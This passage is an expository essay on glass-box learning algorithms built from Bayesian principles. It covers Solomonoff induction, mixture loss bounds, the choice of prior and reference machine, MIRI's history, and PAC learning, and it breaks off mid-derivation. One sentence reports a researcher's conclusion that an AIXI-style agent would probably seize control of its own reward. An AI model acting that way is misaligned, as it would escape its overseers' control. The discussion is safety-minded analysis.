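# Building interpretable learning algorithms from Bayesian principles

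## What a glass-box learner is, and who wants to build one

A glass-box learner is a learning algorithm whose designers chose its parts and update rules for stated reasons and can analyse what those rules do. Black-box training, by contrast, fits a large parametric model, usually a neural network, by a method that leaves the resulting computation unexplained. The leading AI systems of the 2020s are all trained this way. A small group of researchers, most of them in or near a field called agent foundations, want an alternative. They tend to look for it in Bayesian probability theory, a set of rules for weighing rival explanations of data and revising the weights as more data come in.

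The idea goes back at least to 1964, when Ray Solomonoff described a predictor that weighs every explanation a computer could run and favours the simple ones. Marcus Hutter later extended it into AIXI, an ideal agent that acts as well as predicts. No computer can run either one. People who want to build glass-box learners hope that a system based on similar principles can run, that its designers could prove things about it, and that the proofs would be useful if the system became very capable.

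### The algorithm and what it learns

A learning algorithm is different from the learned model, which is whatever the algorithm holds after seeing data. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, illustrates the difference with the fact that tires are usually black. Programmers who typed that fact into an intelligent machine's source code would also have to add that tires come in many kinds, that a few kinds aren't black, and that black ones stop looking black when they get muddy. They would then have to do the same for everything else in the world. An average adult knows about 20,000 words, and most of them come with a similar set of facts. The Cyc project, whose staff began typing in common sense by hand in the 1980s, never caught up with programs that learn. So the source code of a capable machine has to define a learning algorithm, which then learns facts such as the color of tires from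 data.

Such source code might well be simple and legible. But Byrnes points out that this was already true of GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, and nobody finds its 175 billion learned numbers legible. Replacing the numbers with another data structure doesn't obviously help, because a causal diagram with 175 billion arrows between unlabelled nodes, for example, would be about as hard to read.

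People who ask for AI they can understand may therefore be asking for any of four things:

- Short code. A person can read the whole program in an afternoon.
- Understood code. Someone can explain why each step is there and why the steps together produce good predictions.
- A proven guarantee. A theorem limits how badly the algorithm can do, under assumptions that the theorem states.
- Readable learned content. After training, a person can look into the learned model and find, say, where it keeps the colour of tires.

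A glass-box learner is a learning algorithm whose code people understand. Its builders nearly always want a guarantee too. Short code is nice to have but not required, and what the algorithm learns may or may not be readable.

The program that trains a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, shows how much the two can differ. It draws a stretch of text from a large collection. The network, which starts as layers of random numbers, outputs a probability for every possible next word fragment. The program then computes the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gave to the fragment that actually came next. The loss is about 0.7 for a probability of one half and about 4.6 for one in a hundred. The program uses calculus to find which way to change each number to reduce the loss, changes them all slightly, and repeats the process with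 another stretch of text. A working version takes a few hundred lines of code.

The code that trains a neural network is short, and a programmer can follow every line, but nobody can derive from it why the trained network does well on text it never saw. Cole Wyeth observes in *Paradigms for computation* (2025) that computational learning theory, the study of how many examples and how much running time a learner needs, has no convincing explanation for this. As far as he can tell, nobody has proved even a probabilistic guarantee for a large language model. A commenter on his post adds that the theory's existing bounds are vacuous for realistic networks, meaning too loose to rule out even terrible performance. Interpretability researchers have so far recovered only fragments of what some networks compute.

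A language model also picks up patterns from the text it is given while it runs, without any change to its stored numbers. The trained network does this learning, not the short loop that produced the network. As Wyeth puts it, with pretraining even the learner is learned, so someone who understood the loop perfectly would still not understand the learner that people deploy.

### Hypotheses, priors and updating

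In Bayesian learning, a hypothesis is a possible explanation of the data, precise enough to assign a probability to any next observation. The hypothesis class is the set of hypotheses the learner considers. In the tire example, it might contain three hypotheses: that 10, 50 or 90 per cent of tires are black. The prior is the set of weights the hypotheses have before any data arrive, here one third each.

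When a tire comes into view, the learner updates. It multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability which that hypothesis gave to the observation, then rescales the weights so that they add up to one:

new weight = (old weight × probability given to the observation) ÷ (sum of the same product over all hypotheses)

This is Bayes' rule, and the revised weights are the posterior. To predict the next tire, the learner averages the predictions of all three hypotheses, using their current weights. A predictor that works this way is called a Bayesian mixture.

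| Tires seen | Weight on "10% black" | Weight on "50% black" | Weight on "90% black" | Predicted chance that the next is black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 33% | 33% | 50% |
| One black | 7% | 33% | 60% | 71% |
| Five black | under 0.1% | 5% | 95% | 88% |
| Five black, then one brown with mud | under 0.1% | 21% | 79% | 82% |

The mixture doesn't require choosing one candidate over the rest. One muddy tire lowers its confidence but doesn't erase what the first five contributed. The rule itself determines the size of the drop, so nobody has to tune a setting for it.

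This toy learner has all four properties. The code would take a dozen lines, each step is a rule of probability, theorems limit its total loss, and what it learns is stored as three labelled weights. But this is easy only because the learner covers one colour of one object. If the true share of black tires is 70 per cent, no hypothesis on the list is right, and more data won't fix that. To learn that mud hides the colour, it would need hypotheses in which mud matters, and someone has to supply those or a way of generating them. The main problem for builders is how much of the toy's transparency would remain with enough hypotheses to cover the world.

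### Two uses of Bayesian theory

Agent foundations is the mostly mathematical study of what an agent is. An agent is something that has goals, learns about its surroundings and acts on what it has learnt. The field's standard topics include how an agent can model a world that contains the agent, how it should choose among actions, and how it should treat mathematical facts that it hasn't had time to compute. In *Agent foundations*, Alex Altair (2025) places the field somewhere between mathematics and science, because it studies a real phenomenon with almost entirely mathematical methods. He sees no use for experiments in his own work, since the powerful agents that concern him don't exist yet. He compares the field to the theory of computation, which Alan Turing and others worked out before anyone had built a general-purpose computer.

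A long comment under Altair's post attacks this. Humans and somewhat agentic language models already exist, and the models are cheap to query, so if a theory of agents yields no findings about either, the critic sees little reason to trust it on the first dangerous system. The critic also suspects that computation was a lucky case, one of the few intuitive ideas with a clean formal core. Another commenter listed concepts that began as armchair reasoning, from Einstein's thought experiments on simultaneity to Szilard's answer to Maxwell's demon, and the critic answered that experiments then tested and refined those theories. The critic seems right on this narrow point, which is also a reason to care whether anyone in the field intends to build something, because outsiders can measure a running learner.

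In June 2025 Wyeth observed that some agent-foundations researchers want to build Bayesian, or at least Bayes-inspired, glass-box learning algorithms from the ground up, and that people seldom distinguish this from a more common use of the same theory, which is to describe finished systems. In the common use, researchers work out the best possible performance on some decision problem and assume that a sufficiently capable AI, however it was trained, will perform about that well. Wyeth calls this a retreat and acknowledges that it gives up on explaining how the system came to be. Builders would instead write down the prior and the update rule and run them. Wyeth thinks they might also endorse a more ambitious claim, that some future Bayesian theory will absorb computational learning theory. He finds it plausible that the success of very large networks can only be explained by a strong built-in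 bias towards some patterns, which could be expressed as a prior.

In *Glass box learners want to be black box* (2025), Wyeth describes the builders' ideal as a clean functional program, with careful comments that explain the precisely chosen prior and the decision rules that let the program take off towards superhuman ability. He describes this ideal in order to question it.

### Did MIRI mean to build one?

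Wyeth's *Modeling versus Implementation* (2025) traces the ambition to build glass-box learners to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, where much of agent foundations began. As he understands it, MIRI "intended to build principled glass-box agents based on Bayesian decision theory". Under that theory, an agent should take the action with the highest expected value under its current weights. He thinks researchers near MIRI inherited the habit of planning to implement their theories some day.

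A reply under the post calls that sentence "not just misleading, but wrong". According to the commenter, MIRI's researchers aimed for a highly reliable agent design only in the sense that a teenager taking physics wants to build rockets. They knew that they didn't know enough, and were trying to find out what they were confused about, which they called deconfusion. They did not assume that Bayesian decision theory or a glass box would work. They stopped largely because the work was slow and language models were improving too fast for the theory to be ready in time. The commenter mentions having helped Issa Rice write a paper on the ways such research could be useful, "only two" of which involved building agents. That paper has two authors, so the commenter is presumably the other one, David Manheim.

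Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, separate four cases for the research. It might help AI safety incidentally. It might remove confusion about minds and agency, even if it never produces a precise theory. It might yield a theory precise enough for engineers to specify an agent from the ground up. Or it might yield a theory that predicts roughly what any agent will do, including a black box that someone else built. By these definitions, only the third case is about building agents, whereas the commenter remembered two.

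Rice and Manheim, elaborating a distinction made by Abram Demski, then a MIRI researcher, compare building and predicting to two logical quantifiers. A builder needs there to *exist* one advanced system that people understand well enough to trust, while a predictor needs a theory that holds *for all* advanced systems, which sounds far harder. The comparison is perhaps a little too simple, since the two tasks call for different kinds of understanding. Writing a perfect chess program, for example, is not an easier version of summarising how an arbitrary program plays.

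They also collect the objections to precise specification, which are relevant to every glass-box project. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, expects theories of rationality to stay too imprecise to build further layers of theory and engineering on. Paul Christiano, also an AI safety researcher, appears to think that the details of good reasoning are messy, which would mean there is no clean theory of it to find. Daniel Dewey, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, said that AIXI and Solomonoff's predictor, which are very close to this style of work, did not seem to have been any use for real systems.

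MIRI's own documents support the reply for the years after 2014. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) asked for an understanding of exactly what problem a system is meant to solve and exactly why a given practical system should solve it. They wrote that the second would have to wait until practical systems existed. They took chess as their model, where Claude Shannon in 1950 described ideal play as a search through a tree of all possible moves. No machine can build the full tree, but without that idea it would be hard to justify confidence in any shortcut. Soares and Fallenstein expected a theory of agents to help in the same way, even if it proved too idealised to implement directly. MIRI's *2018 Update Our New Research Directions* (2018) has a section on why deconfusion matters so much to the institute. MIRI wrote that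 one of its main priorities since 2014 had been a better conceptual understanding of embedded agency, meaning agents that are part of the world they reason about.

Earlier evidence favours Wyeth. MIRI began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* lists Flare, a programming language meant to help create a superhuman AI, among the institute's first projects. In Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the institute, contrasted a "massive kluge of machine learning" with an architecture built from the ground up for safety, as engineers build autopilots. Wei Dai's *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025) cites a passage according to which Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, usually spoke of MIRI itself, or some equivalent,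 creating a Friendly AI. Dai remarks that everybody in the community knew this twelve years earlier, but that it now takes digging to establish.

So MIRI probably did mean to build an AI, at least for its first decade or so, and the reply is too strong if it denies that. There is less evidence that MIRI meant the AI to be a Bayesian glass box. Soares and Fallenstein discuss Solomonoff's and Hutter's formalisms at length, but much of what they say is about what these leave out, starting with the fact that a real agent is part of its environment. For MIRI the question is now a historical one, as the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024) ranks policy and communications above research.

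### From modelling to implementation

Individual researchers kept the ambition to different degrees. Wyeth calls his approach modelling, meaning that he makes an abstract model of a superintelligent agent and draws safety conclusions from it. A commenter on the same post described a range of approaches between modelling and full implementation, ordered by how closely what the theorems describe matches the code that runs.

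1. The theorems are about the exact algorithm in the AI, and formal verification can check them against the code as written.
2. The theorems, or at least serious conjectures, are about an algorithm that is vaguely feasible but impractical, perhaps because rival designs outperform it. The code that runs is conceptually very close to it, with good arguments that the differences don't spoil the safety properties.
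3. The code resembles the ideal algorithm about as much as DQN resembles Q-learning. Q-learning keeps a table of how good each action is in each situation. DQN, a system from the AI company DeepMind, replaces the table with a neural network and relies on heuristics to make it work.
4. The ideal model is something like AIXI, which nobody can run and which looks little like any real AI. There is still some reason to expect real systems to share its properties.

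The commenter says two things matter besides closeness to the code. One is the strength of the evidence for the formal statement, which ranges from a full proof down to a failure to find counterexamples. The other is how well one can justify or test the model's assumptions. A proof about the exact code is of little use if the assumptions remove the hard part of the problem.

Practical learners contain heuristics, rules that work although nobody has proved that they do. These seem to push every real system down to the DQN level, but the commenter suggests some ways to resist this. Designers can state the property they need from a heuristic as a conjecture and test it. They can also confine the heuristic, for instance by accepting only suggestions that come with a formal certificate that a simple checker can verify. Or they can bound the whole system's regret, which is its total shortfall against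 a fixed, simple policy such as doing nothing. If the comparison is doing nothing, the system does not end up much worse than if it had never acted, whatever the heuristic outputs. The most speculative proposal is to prove safety for a randomly chosen heuristic, which guarantees nothing about the actual one but is some evidence that the overall scheme is robust. Another participant thought it unrealistic to get beyond the DQN level, and received a joking reply that accepted the challenge.

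Wyeth has chosen to work at the AIXI end. He thinks his models are good for showing that a safety plan fails, but is warier of using them to show that one works. He places Vanessa Kosoy and Demski at the other end. Kosoy wants to implement an agent based on infra-Bayesian physicalism. This is a branch of infra-Bayesianism, the theory she developed with Alex Appel for learners that cannot justify a single probability distribution. Demski wants to implement a version of updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy it would have chosen before it saw its evidence. So far each has a theory, which Wyeth says they themselves regard as somewhat idealised or incomplete, and code is to come later. The label "glass box" may also fit Kosoy's work only loosely, because another comment in the thread points out that her programme starts from properties an agent should satisfy. In principle,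 one could prove theorems about a black box that had those properties.

Program-synthesis researchers in computational cognitive science, including Josh Tenenbaum and Zenna Tavares, start from code instead of a theorem. They look for programs that explain data, and Wyeth credits them with writing functional programs to compete with deep learning right now, but he doesn't mention theorems about those programs. The DQN level is probably the nearest fit, though the range suits them badly because it measures the gap between a theorem and code.

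### What a builder has to show

All builders who want their learner to replace a neural network, and to be safer than one, face the same three requirements. The learner needs a guarantee whose assumptions could hold in practice. Its computation must be feasible. The tire learner updates three weights, while a learner with one weight for every 100-bit program would have to update about 10³⁰. The learner must also perform well, and Wyeth, who dabbles in building such learners and wants the effort to succeed, suspects that overtaking deep learning will be rather hard.

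Readability is a separate test because the learned model grows with the data even when the algorithm stays fixed. Wyeth doubts that any elegant glass-box learner remains a glass box as it learns, partly because of an impossibility theorem by Shane Legg. A learner could also pass all of these tests and still be dangerous. AIXI's definition is short and its designer can account for every term in it, but Wyeth concludes from that definition that such an agent would probably seize control of its own reward.

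## Choosing the hypotheses and the prior

The tire learner had three hypotheses with equal weights, and nobody argued for either the list or the weights. Someone who builds a serious learner has to argue for both, because Bayes' rule settles everything after that. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, set out the construction for any class whose members one can number, even if the numbering never ends:

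1. List the hypotheses. Each has to give a probability to every possible sequence of observations.
2. Give every hypothesis a weight above zero, so that the weights add up to one.
3. Predict the next observation with the mixture.
4. When the observation arrives, update the weights by Bayes' rule and return to step 3.

### Three coins

Suppose a learner has to predict the tosses of a coin whose chance of heads is 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. Most coins are fair, so the builder gives the fair coin a prior weight of 1/2 and the other two 1/4 each. In eight tosses, the coin lands heads three times, tails once, then heads four more times.

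The table gives log loss in bits, using logarithms to base two. A prediction that gave probability 1/2 to what happened has a log loss of one bit, and a prediction that gave it 1/4 has a log loss of two bits.

| Tosses so far | Weight on 0.25 | Weight on 0.5 | Weight on 0.75 | Predicted chance of heads next | Mixture's total loss | 0.75 coin's total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 50% | 25% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
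| Three heads | 2% | 36% | 61% | 65% | 2.54 | 1.25 |
| Three heads, one tail | 5% | 52% | 44% | 60% | 4.05 | 3.25 |
| All eight | 0.1% | 19% | 81% | 70% | 6.60 | 4.91 |

In total, the mixture loses 1.69 bits more than the 0.75 coin, which did best. It loses less than the fair coin, which loses exactly 8 bits, even though the builder's prior favoured the fair coin.

### The bound

The mixture's probability for a whole sequence is a sum with one term for each hypothesis. The term for a hypothesis with prior weight w is w times the probability which that hypothesis gives to the sequence. No term is negative, so the sum is at least as large as any one of them:

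mixture's probability ≥ w × hypothesis's probability

mixture's log loss ≤ hypothesis's log loss + log₂(1/w)

The second line is minus the logarithm of the first. For the 0.75 coin, w is 1/4, so the excess is at most 2 bits, however many tosses there are. Sterkenburg (2026) gives essentially this proof in *Solomonoff induction*, and the same argument appears in *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) as a fundamental property of Bayesian mixtures.

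The derivation doesn't assume anything about where the data came from, so the bound holds for every sequence, even one chosen by an opponent. If the opponent alternates heads and tails for eight tosses, the fair coin loses 8 bits and the mixture loses 8.60, which is within the one extra bit that a prior weight of 1/2 allows. A person who noticed the alternation would soon lose almost nothing, but the bound only compares the mixture with hypotheses on the builder's list, which doesn't include alternation.

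The excess can also be calculated from the weights. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, writes a hypothesis's current weight as its prior weight times its probability for the data, divided by the mixture's probability for the data. The excess is therefore the logarithm of the ratio of the current weight to the prior weight. For the 0.75 coin, that is log₂(0.81 ÷ 0.25), or 1.69 bits again. A weight cannot exceed one, so the excess reaches its limit only when the learner is certain of the hypothesis.

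If a builder gives N hypotheses equal weights, the bound is log₂ N, which is just under 10 bits for a thousand hypotheses and just under 20 for a million. This is very little when spread over a long run of data. The lecture notes *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) point out that the result does not require realizability, the assumption that the true source is on the list. It also does not require independent examples, which PAC bounds, the usual guarantees of statistical learning theory, typically assume.

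If the true source is on the list, a small excess in log loss also limits the excess in other kinds of loss. Rathmanner and Hutter show that, for any loss between 0 and 1, such as counting wrong guesses, the square root of the mixture's expected total exceeds the square root of the best possible total by at most √(2 ln(1/w)). With the 0.75 coin, someone who knew the coin would always guess heads and make about 100 mistakes in 400 tosses. The mixture would make at most 136 on average. Over 40,000 tosses the figures are 10,000 and 10,336, a difference of about 3 per cent.

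A builder could also pick the single best hypothesis at each step instead of averaging. The minimum description length principle picks the one with the smallest sum of complexity penalty and log loss on the data. The chosen hypothesis is easier to read than a mixture, and its predictions converge to the right ones if the truth is in the class. But Leike notes that the choice can keep changing forever. The chosen hypothesis may also give probability zero to something that then happens, incurring an infinite log loss. A mixture avoids this as long as at least one hypothesis with remaining weight gives the event nonzero probability.

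### From coins to programs

The choice of three possible biases is arbitrary. A builder could allow every bias between 0 and 1 and spread the prior evenly over them. The proof above then fails, because each individual bias has a weight of zero. Rathmanner and Hutter describe how to repair it by comparing the mixture with a small neighbourhood of biases around the true one. This adds a term that grows with the logarithm of the number of observations.

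For an even prior, the calculation reduces to Laplace's rule, in which the predicted chance of heads is the number of heads so far plus one, divided by the number of tosses plus two. After the eight tosses this is 80 per cent. The total loss is 6.17 bits, less than the 6.60 of the three-coin mixture, although the class is infinitely larger. The loss exceeds that of the best bias by at most log₂(n + 1) bits after n tosses, or about 10 bits after a thousand. A large class can therefore add little loss and require little computing time.

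It is still a class of coins, though, and it will never predict an alternating sequence. Solomonoff's idea was to include every pattern that a computer can produce. His construction needs a universal machine, meaning a computer that can imitate any other if it gets the right instructions. A program is a string of bits, and a program of length L gets weight 2^−L, which is the chance that L flips of a fair coin would spell it out. The Solomonoff prior gives a string of data x the probability

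M(x) = sum of 2^−length(p) over all programs p whose output begins with x

where the sum leaves out any program that merely adds bits to a shorter one which already does the job. In other words, M(x) is the probability that the machine prints x, possibly followed by more, when its input is random.

Deterministic programs can still represent hypotheses that involve chance. A short program can read the random bits that follow it and turn them into, say, tosses of a coin with a 0.75 chance of heads. Leike cites a proof that M is equivalent to a Bayesian mixture in which each hypothesis has a weight proportional to 2^−K, where K is the hypothesis's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program for it.

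The log-loss bound carries over to M. Young (2026) states in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* that M's total log loss exceeds any machine's by less than the length of the instructions that make the universal machine imitate that machine. If a 100-bit program generates the data without any randomness, M's total loss is therefore at most about 100 bits. When M guesses a binary digit wrong, it has given the right digit a probability of 1/2 or less, which adds at least one bit of loss. So M makes at most about 100 wrong guesses, no matter how long the data sequence is.

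If chance is involved, wrong guesses never stop, so the relevant measure is how far M's probabilities are from the true ones. The error at each step is the squared difference between M's probability that the next digit is 0 and the true probability, averaged over the data that the source might have produced. Solomonoff proved in 1978 that, for any computable source of binary data, these errors sum to at most K × ln 2 ÷ 2 over all steps. Vitányi and Li, in *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity*, state the theorem with this constant.

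For a source with a complexity of 100 bits, the expected total excess log loss is at most 100 bits, or 69.3 in natural logarithms. A standard inequality limits the squared error at each step to half the expected excess loss at that step, so the squared errors sum to at most 34.7. Also counting the error in the probability of a 1 doubles this limit. On average, M can be off by 0.1 or more on at most about 3,500 of its infinitely many predictions, and by 0.5 or more on at most 139.

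In *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, Hutter calls this the key result that justifies using Solomonoff's predictor "for long sequences of low complexity". Both conditions matter, because if the shortest description of the source takes a billion bits, the bound is about 350 million, which is of little use to anyone with less data than that. In one sense, M also learns slowly even in easy cases. On a computable sequence, its probability for the correct next digit approaches one, but Leike notes that it does so more slowly than any computable function. This happens because short programs that copy the pattern for a long time and then depart from it always keep a little weight.

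### Why nobody can run it

To estimate M for the data 1101, one could run the first program for one step, then the first two programs for two steps each, then the first three for three steps, and so on. Whenever the output of a program not yet counted begins with 1101, one adds that program's weight to a running total. The total approaches M(1101) from below. A function that a program can approximate in this way is called lower semicomputable.

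The procedure has no stopping point. A ten-bit program that has printed nothing after a billion steps might still print 1101 later, which would add about 0.001 to the total. No general method can determine whether it will. So the total at any time is a lower bound on M(1101), but there is no way to know how close it is.

Predictions are harder to approximate than M itself. After 1101, the probability that the next digit is 1 is M(11011) divided by M(1101). The estimates of both numbers rise as the computation continues, but their ratio can rise or fall, and Young notes that the division removes lower semicomputability. Stopping the computation therefore gives neither the answer nor a reliable bound on it.

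No computable predictor can be as general, because each one fails badly on some computable sequence. Hilary Putnam showed this in 1963 in a critique of the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic, and Sterkenburg gives a short version of the argument. An opponent can run any computable predictor and, at every step, pick a digit to which it gives a probability of 1/2 or less. The predictor then loses at least one bit per step. But the opponent's procedure is itself a program, so some program predicts the sequence perfectly.

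This affects what "universal" can mean. On one reading, the predictor succeeds whenever nature is computable, but it is hard to say what evidence would support the assumption that it is. Sterkenburg considers a more modest reading, on which the predictor does about as well as any method people could actually use. This requires no assumption about nature, but people can only use computable methods, and Putnam's argument shows that the universal predictor is not computable. Leonid Levin's refinement of Solomonoff's theory works with lower semicomputable functions instead of computable ones. Sterkenburg concludes that this doesn't avoid the problem, because a generalised form of Putnam's argument still applies. That seems right for builders, who need predictions they can compute.

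### What the reference machine costs

The length of a program depends on the machine that runs it. If one universal machine can simulate another with an interpreter of c bits, then switching from the second machine to the first lengthens the shortest programs by at most c bits. Simple Turing machines can often simulate each other with a few hundred bits. An interpreter of 300 bits adds 300 bits to the log-loss bound and about 104 to the bound on squared error, however much data there is.

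Even a tiny constant can hide a strange prior. Any universal machine can be modified to check the first digit of its input. If the digit is 0, the new machine prints a thousand heads and then tails forever, and if it is 1, the new machine runs the old one on the remaining digits. The new machine is still universal, and every old program is only one bit longer on it, but half the prior weight is now on a coin that changes after a thousand tosses. If "always heads" took 10 bits on the old machine, it takes 11 on the new one, and after a thousand heads the learner would put the odds on tails at roughly a thousand to one. One more head would rule out the strange hypothesis, but the learner would incur a log loss of about 10 bits on that toss.

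For a pure predictor, the damage from a bad choice of machine is bounded by a constant. That constant can be arbitrarily large, because a machine can put any number of strange hypotheses ahead of the sensible ones. Leike points out that it can be too large to allow any finite-time guarantee that holds regardless of the machine. A bad choice is much more serious for an agent, which may avoid the observation that would correct its beliefs.

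Leike and Hutter, in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), report an attempt by Markus Müller to pick out a natural machine. He imagined a process that moves from machine to machine, preferring those with short interpreters, and counted as natural the machines where it would spend most of its time in the long run. The attempt fails because the process has no stable long-run proportions. One can also require that a machine and some standard machine each have a short interpreter on the other, but then somebody has to choose the standard machine.

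Another way to handle the choice of machine is to put a prior over the machines as well. In *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, Young proves that a mixture of universal mixtures is itself a universal mixture, so the learner's designer must still choose the weights on the machines. But the prior over machines is useful because the learner also updates these weights when it updates on a collection of example sequences, so training data can correct a poor initial choice. The total loss incurred during this correction again depends on the initial weight.

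A more practical response is to settle the matter by convention. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) proposes that everyone agree on one minimal machine and openly count the bits needed for an interpreter for whatever language they prefer. This makes results comparable, because nobody can hide knowledge of the answer in the machine, but it doesn't show that the agreed machine suits the world.

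People who write learners face the problem when they choose a programming language, because that language is their reference machine. Anything with a built-in function has a short program, so the language's library is part of the prior. *Universal Induction with Varying Sets of Combinators* (2013) notes that the choice matters even when a learner searches only for very simple programs. Even slightly interesting tasks require a fairly advanced language, and the details of that language usually have little justification.

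The standard reply to all this is that predictors with different universal machines converge as they see more data. In *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, Neth (2022) argues that this reply isn't available to anyone who also says that approximations solve the problem of computability, because the convergence theorem is about the exact predictors, and two computable approximations to them need not converge with each other. This is probably the most damaging objection for builders, because they can only ever use approximations. They would need to prove convergence again for the algorithm they actually run.

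### A universal class or a restricted one

Rathmanner and Hutter recommend the smallest class that contains the true source, with weights that reflect prior beliefs. Because the weights must add up to one, every unnecessary hypothesis takes weight from the useful ones, which raises log₂(1/w) and slows learning at the start. For induction in general, however, they see essentially no hypothesis that one could safely leave out, so they choose the universal class.

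| Class | Excess log loss over a member | What it takes to run |
|---|---|---|
| Three coins | At most 1 bit for the fair coin, 2 for the others | Three weights |
| Every bias from 0 to 1 | At most log₂(n + 1) bits after n tosses | A count of heads and tails |
| Every program | At most about the length of the program | Impossible |

The statistical argument for a small class is weaker than it looks, because a builder doesn't have to spread the weight evenly. Someone could put 99.9 per cent of the weight on the three coins and 0.1 per cent on the universal class. If the coin is one of the three, this adds 0.0014 bits to the learner's loss. If the tosses alternate, the learner would still find the pattern, with an extra loss of 10 bits. This would be a good trade-off, but nobody can compute the mixture.

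The stronger argument for restricting the class is computing time. Hutter proved his bounds for arbitrary classes and weights, and remarks in *Convergence and Error Bounds for Universal Prediction of Nonbinary Sequences* that a wise choice of class makes the mixture easier to compute. Context tree weighting uses such a class. It quickly computes an exact mixture over models that predict the next symbol from the last few. The builder loses the guarantee for everything outside the class but gets an algorithm that computes the mixture exactly as defined.

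Restricting the hypothesis class means making an assumption about the world, and people disagree about whether a learner can avoid such assumptions. Sterkenburg cites the "no free lunch" results in machine learning, which are usually taken to show that every learner needs assumptions that help in some circumstances and hurt in others. Rathmanner and Hutter object that the classic theorems of this kind average over all possible data sets, as if random noise were as likely as structure, which they find absurd. Their objection to the averaging is reasonable, but a preference for short programs on a particular machine is also an assumption. With a restricted class, one can at least write the assumptions down in full and check them against the data.

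### How a poor prior shows itself

Suppose the coin has a 0.75 chance of heads, but the builder gave nearly all the prior weight to the fair coin and very little to the true hypothesis. Each toss adds an average of 0.19 bits of evidence for the true hypothesis over the fair coin. The true hypothesis therefore becomes more probable than the fair coin after roughly log₂(R)/0.19 tosses, where R is the fair coin's prior weight divided by the true hypothesis's.

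| Prior weight on the true coin | Tosses before it overtakes the fair coin | Excess loss after 10,000 tosses |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 (fair coin 1/2) | About 5 | 2 bits |
| One in a thousand | About 53 | 10 bits |
| One in a million | About 106 | 20 bits |
| 2^−100 | About 530 | 100 bits |
| Zero | Never | About 1,890 bits |

If the prior gives the true hypothesis any weight above zero, the excess loss rises for a while and then levels off. A small weight slows learning, which is acceptable when there is enough data. A weight of zero is the simplest case of a class that doesn't contain the truth. Bayes' rule multiplies weights, so a weight of zero stays at zero whatever the evidence. The learner becomes certain that the coin is fair, predicts heads with a probability of 50 per cent forever, and loses another 0.19 bits on every toss.

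The learner's weights don't reveal the problem, because they look the same as they would if the coin were fair. Detecting it requires comparing the learner's losses with those of a predictor outside the class. Laplace's rule is suitable because, after 10,000 tosses, its total loss is at most about 13 bits more than that of predicting with the true coin's bias. If the gap between the learner and the outside predictor keeps growing linearly, a better hypothesis is either missing from the class or has a tiny weight. A weight of one in a million is almost indistinguishable from zero for the first hundred tosses, and a weight of 2^−10,000 would be for about 53,000.

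For a small class, a builder can settle the question by reading the list of hypotheses. Even then, a weight can later become zero because computers store numbers with limited precision. In the usual format, this happens after the weight halves about 1,100 times, and the hypothesis cannot recover even if later data favour it. Storing the logarithms of the weights avoids this.

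## Comparing the guarantee with statistical learning theory

The mixture bound limits a learner's total log loss on any sequence of data, relative to each hypothesis on its list. Most theorems about machine learning look quite different and belong to statistical learning theory, which grew out of work by Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis around 1970, or to the closely related model of PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, which Leslie Valiant published in 1984. If builders claim an unusually good guarantee for their learner, critics will compare it with these theorems.

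### What the classical theory promises

*Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, 2026) borrows a textbook example in which conservationists count the seabass in a river. They need a program that sorts underwater photographs by whether they show a seabass, so they label some photographs by hand and give them to a learner. A hypothesis is a rule that gives every possible photograph a label. Its training error is the share of the hand-labelled photographs that it gets wrong, and its true error is the chance that it gets a new photograph wrong.

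The theory assumes only that all photographs, old and new, come independently from one fixed source. The learner picks a rule from its hypothesis class. A class is probably approximately correct (PAC) learnable if, for any margin ε and any failure probability δ, there is a number of examples that is enough, whatever the source, to ensure with probability at least 1 − δ that the chosen rule's true error is within ε of the best in the class. "Probably" allows for an unrepresentative sample, and "approximately" refers to the margin.

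This guarantee is about the method before any data arrive. If many people drew their own samples and used the same learner, at least about 95 per cent of them would get a good rule. Sterkenburg warns that the guarantee doesn't directly give the probability that the rule from one particular sample is good. A Bayesian posterior does give that probability, but only for people who accept the prior.

### Counting hypotheses, or weighting them

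Suppose that the class contains 2^20 rules, about a million, and that one of them is perfect. The learner returns any rule that makes no mistakes on the examples. To find how many examples it needs for a 95 per cent chance of a true error of at most 5 per cent:

1. Take any rule with a true error above 5 per cent. The chance that it labels m independent examples correctly is less than 0.95^m, which is less than e^(−0.05m).
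2. There are fewer than 2^20 such rules, so the chance that at least one of them gets through all m examples is less than 2^20 × e^(−0.05m).
3. Choose m large enough to bring this down to 0.05.

With N rules in the class, the general result is

m ≥ (ln N + ln(1/δ)) ÷ ε

Here that is (13.86 + 3.00) ÷ 0.05, or 337.2, so 338 examples are enough. The number needed grows slowly with the size of the class. Doubling the class adds 14 examples, and squaring it, to about a trillion rules, raises the total only to 615. For the original class, reducing the allowed error to 1 per cent raises the total to 1,686.

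Step 2 treats all rules alike. Someone could instead give each rule a weight w before seeing the data, with the weights adding up to at most one, and allow each bad rule a failure probability of w × δ. The failure probabilities still add up to at most δ. The number of examples needed before a rule without mistakes can be trusted becomes

m ≥ (ln(1/w) + ln(1/δ)) ÷ ε

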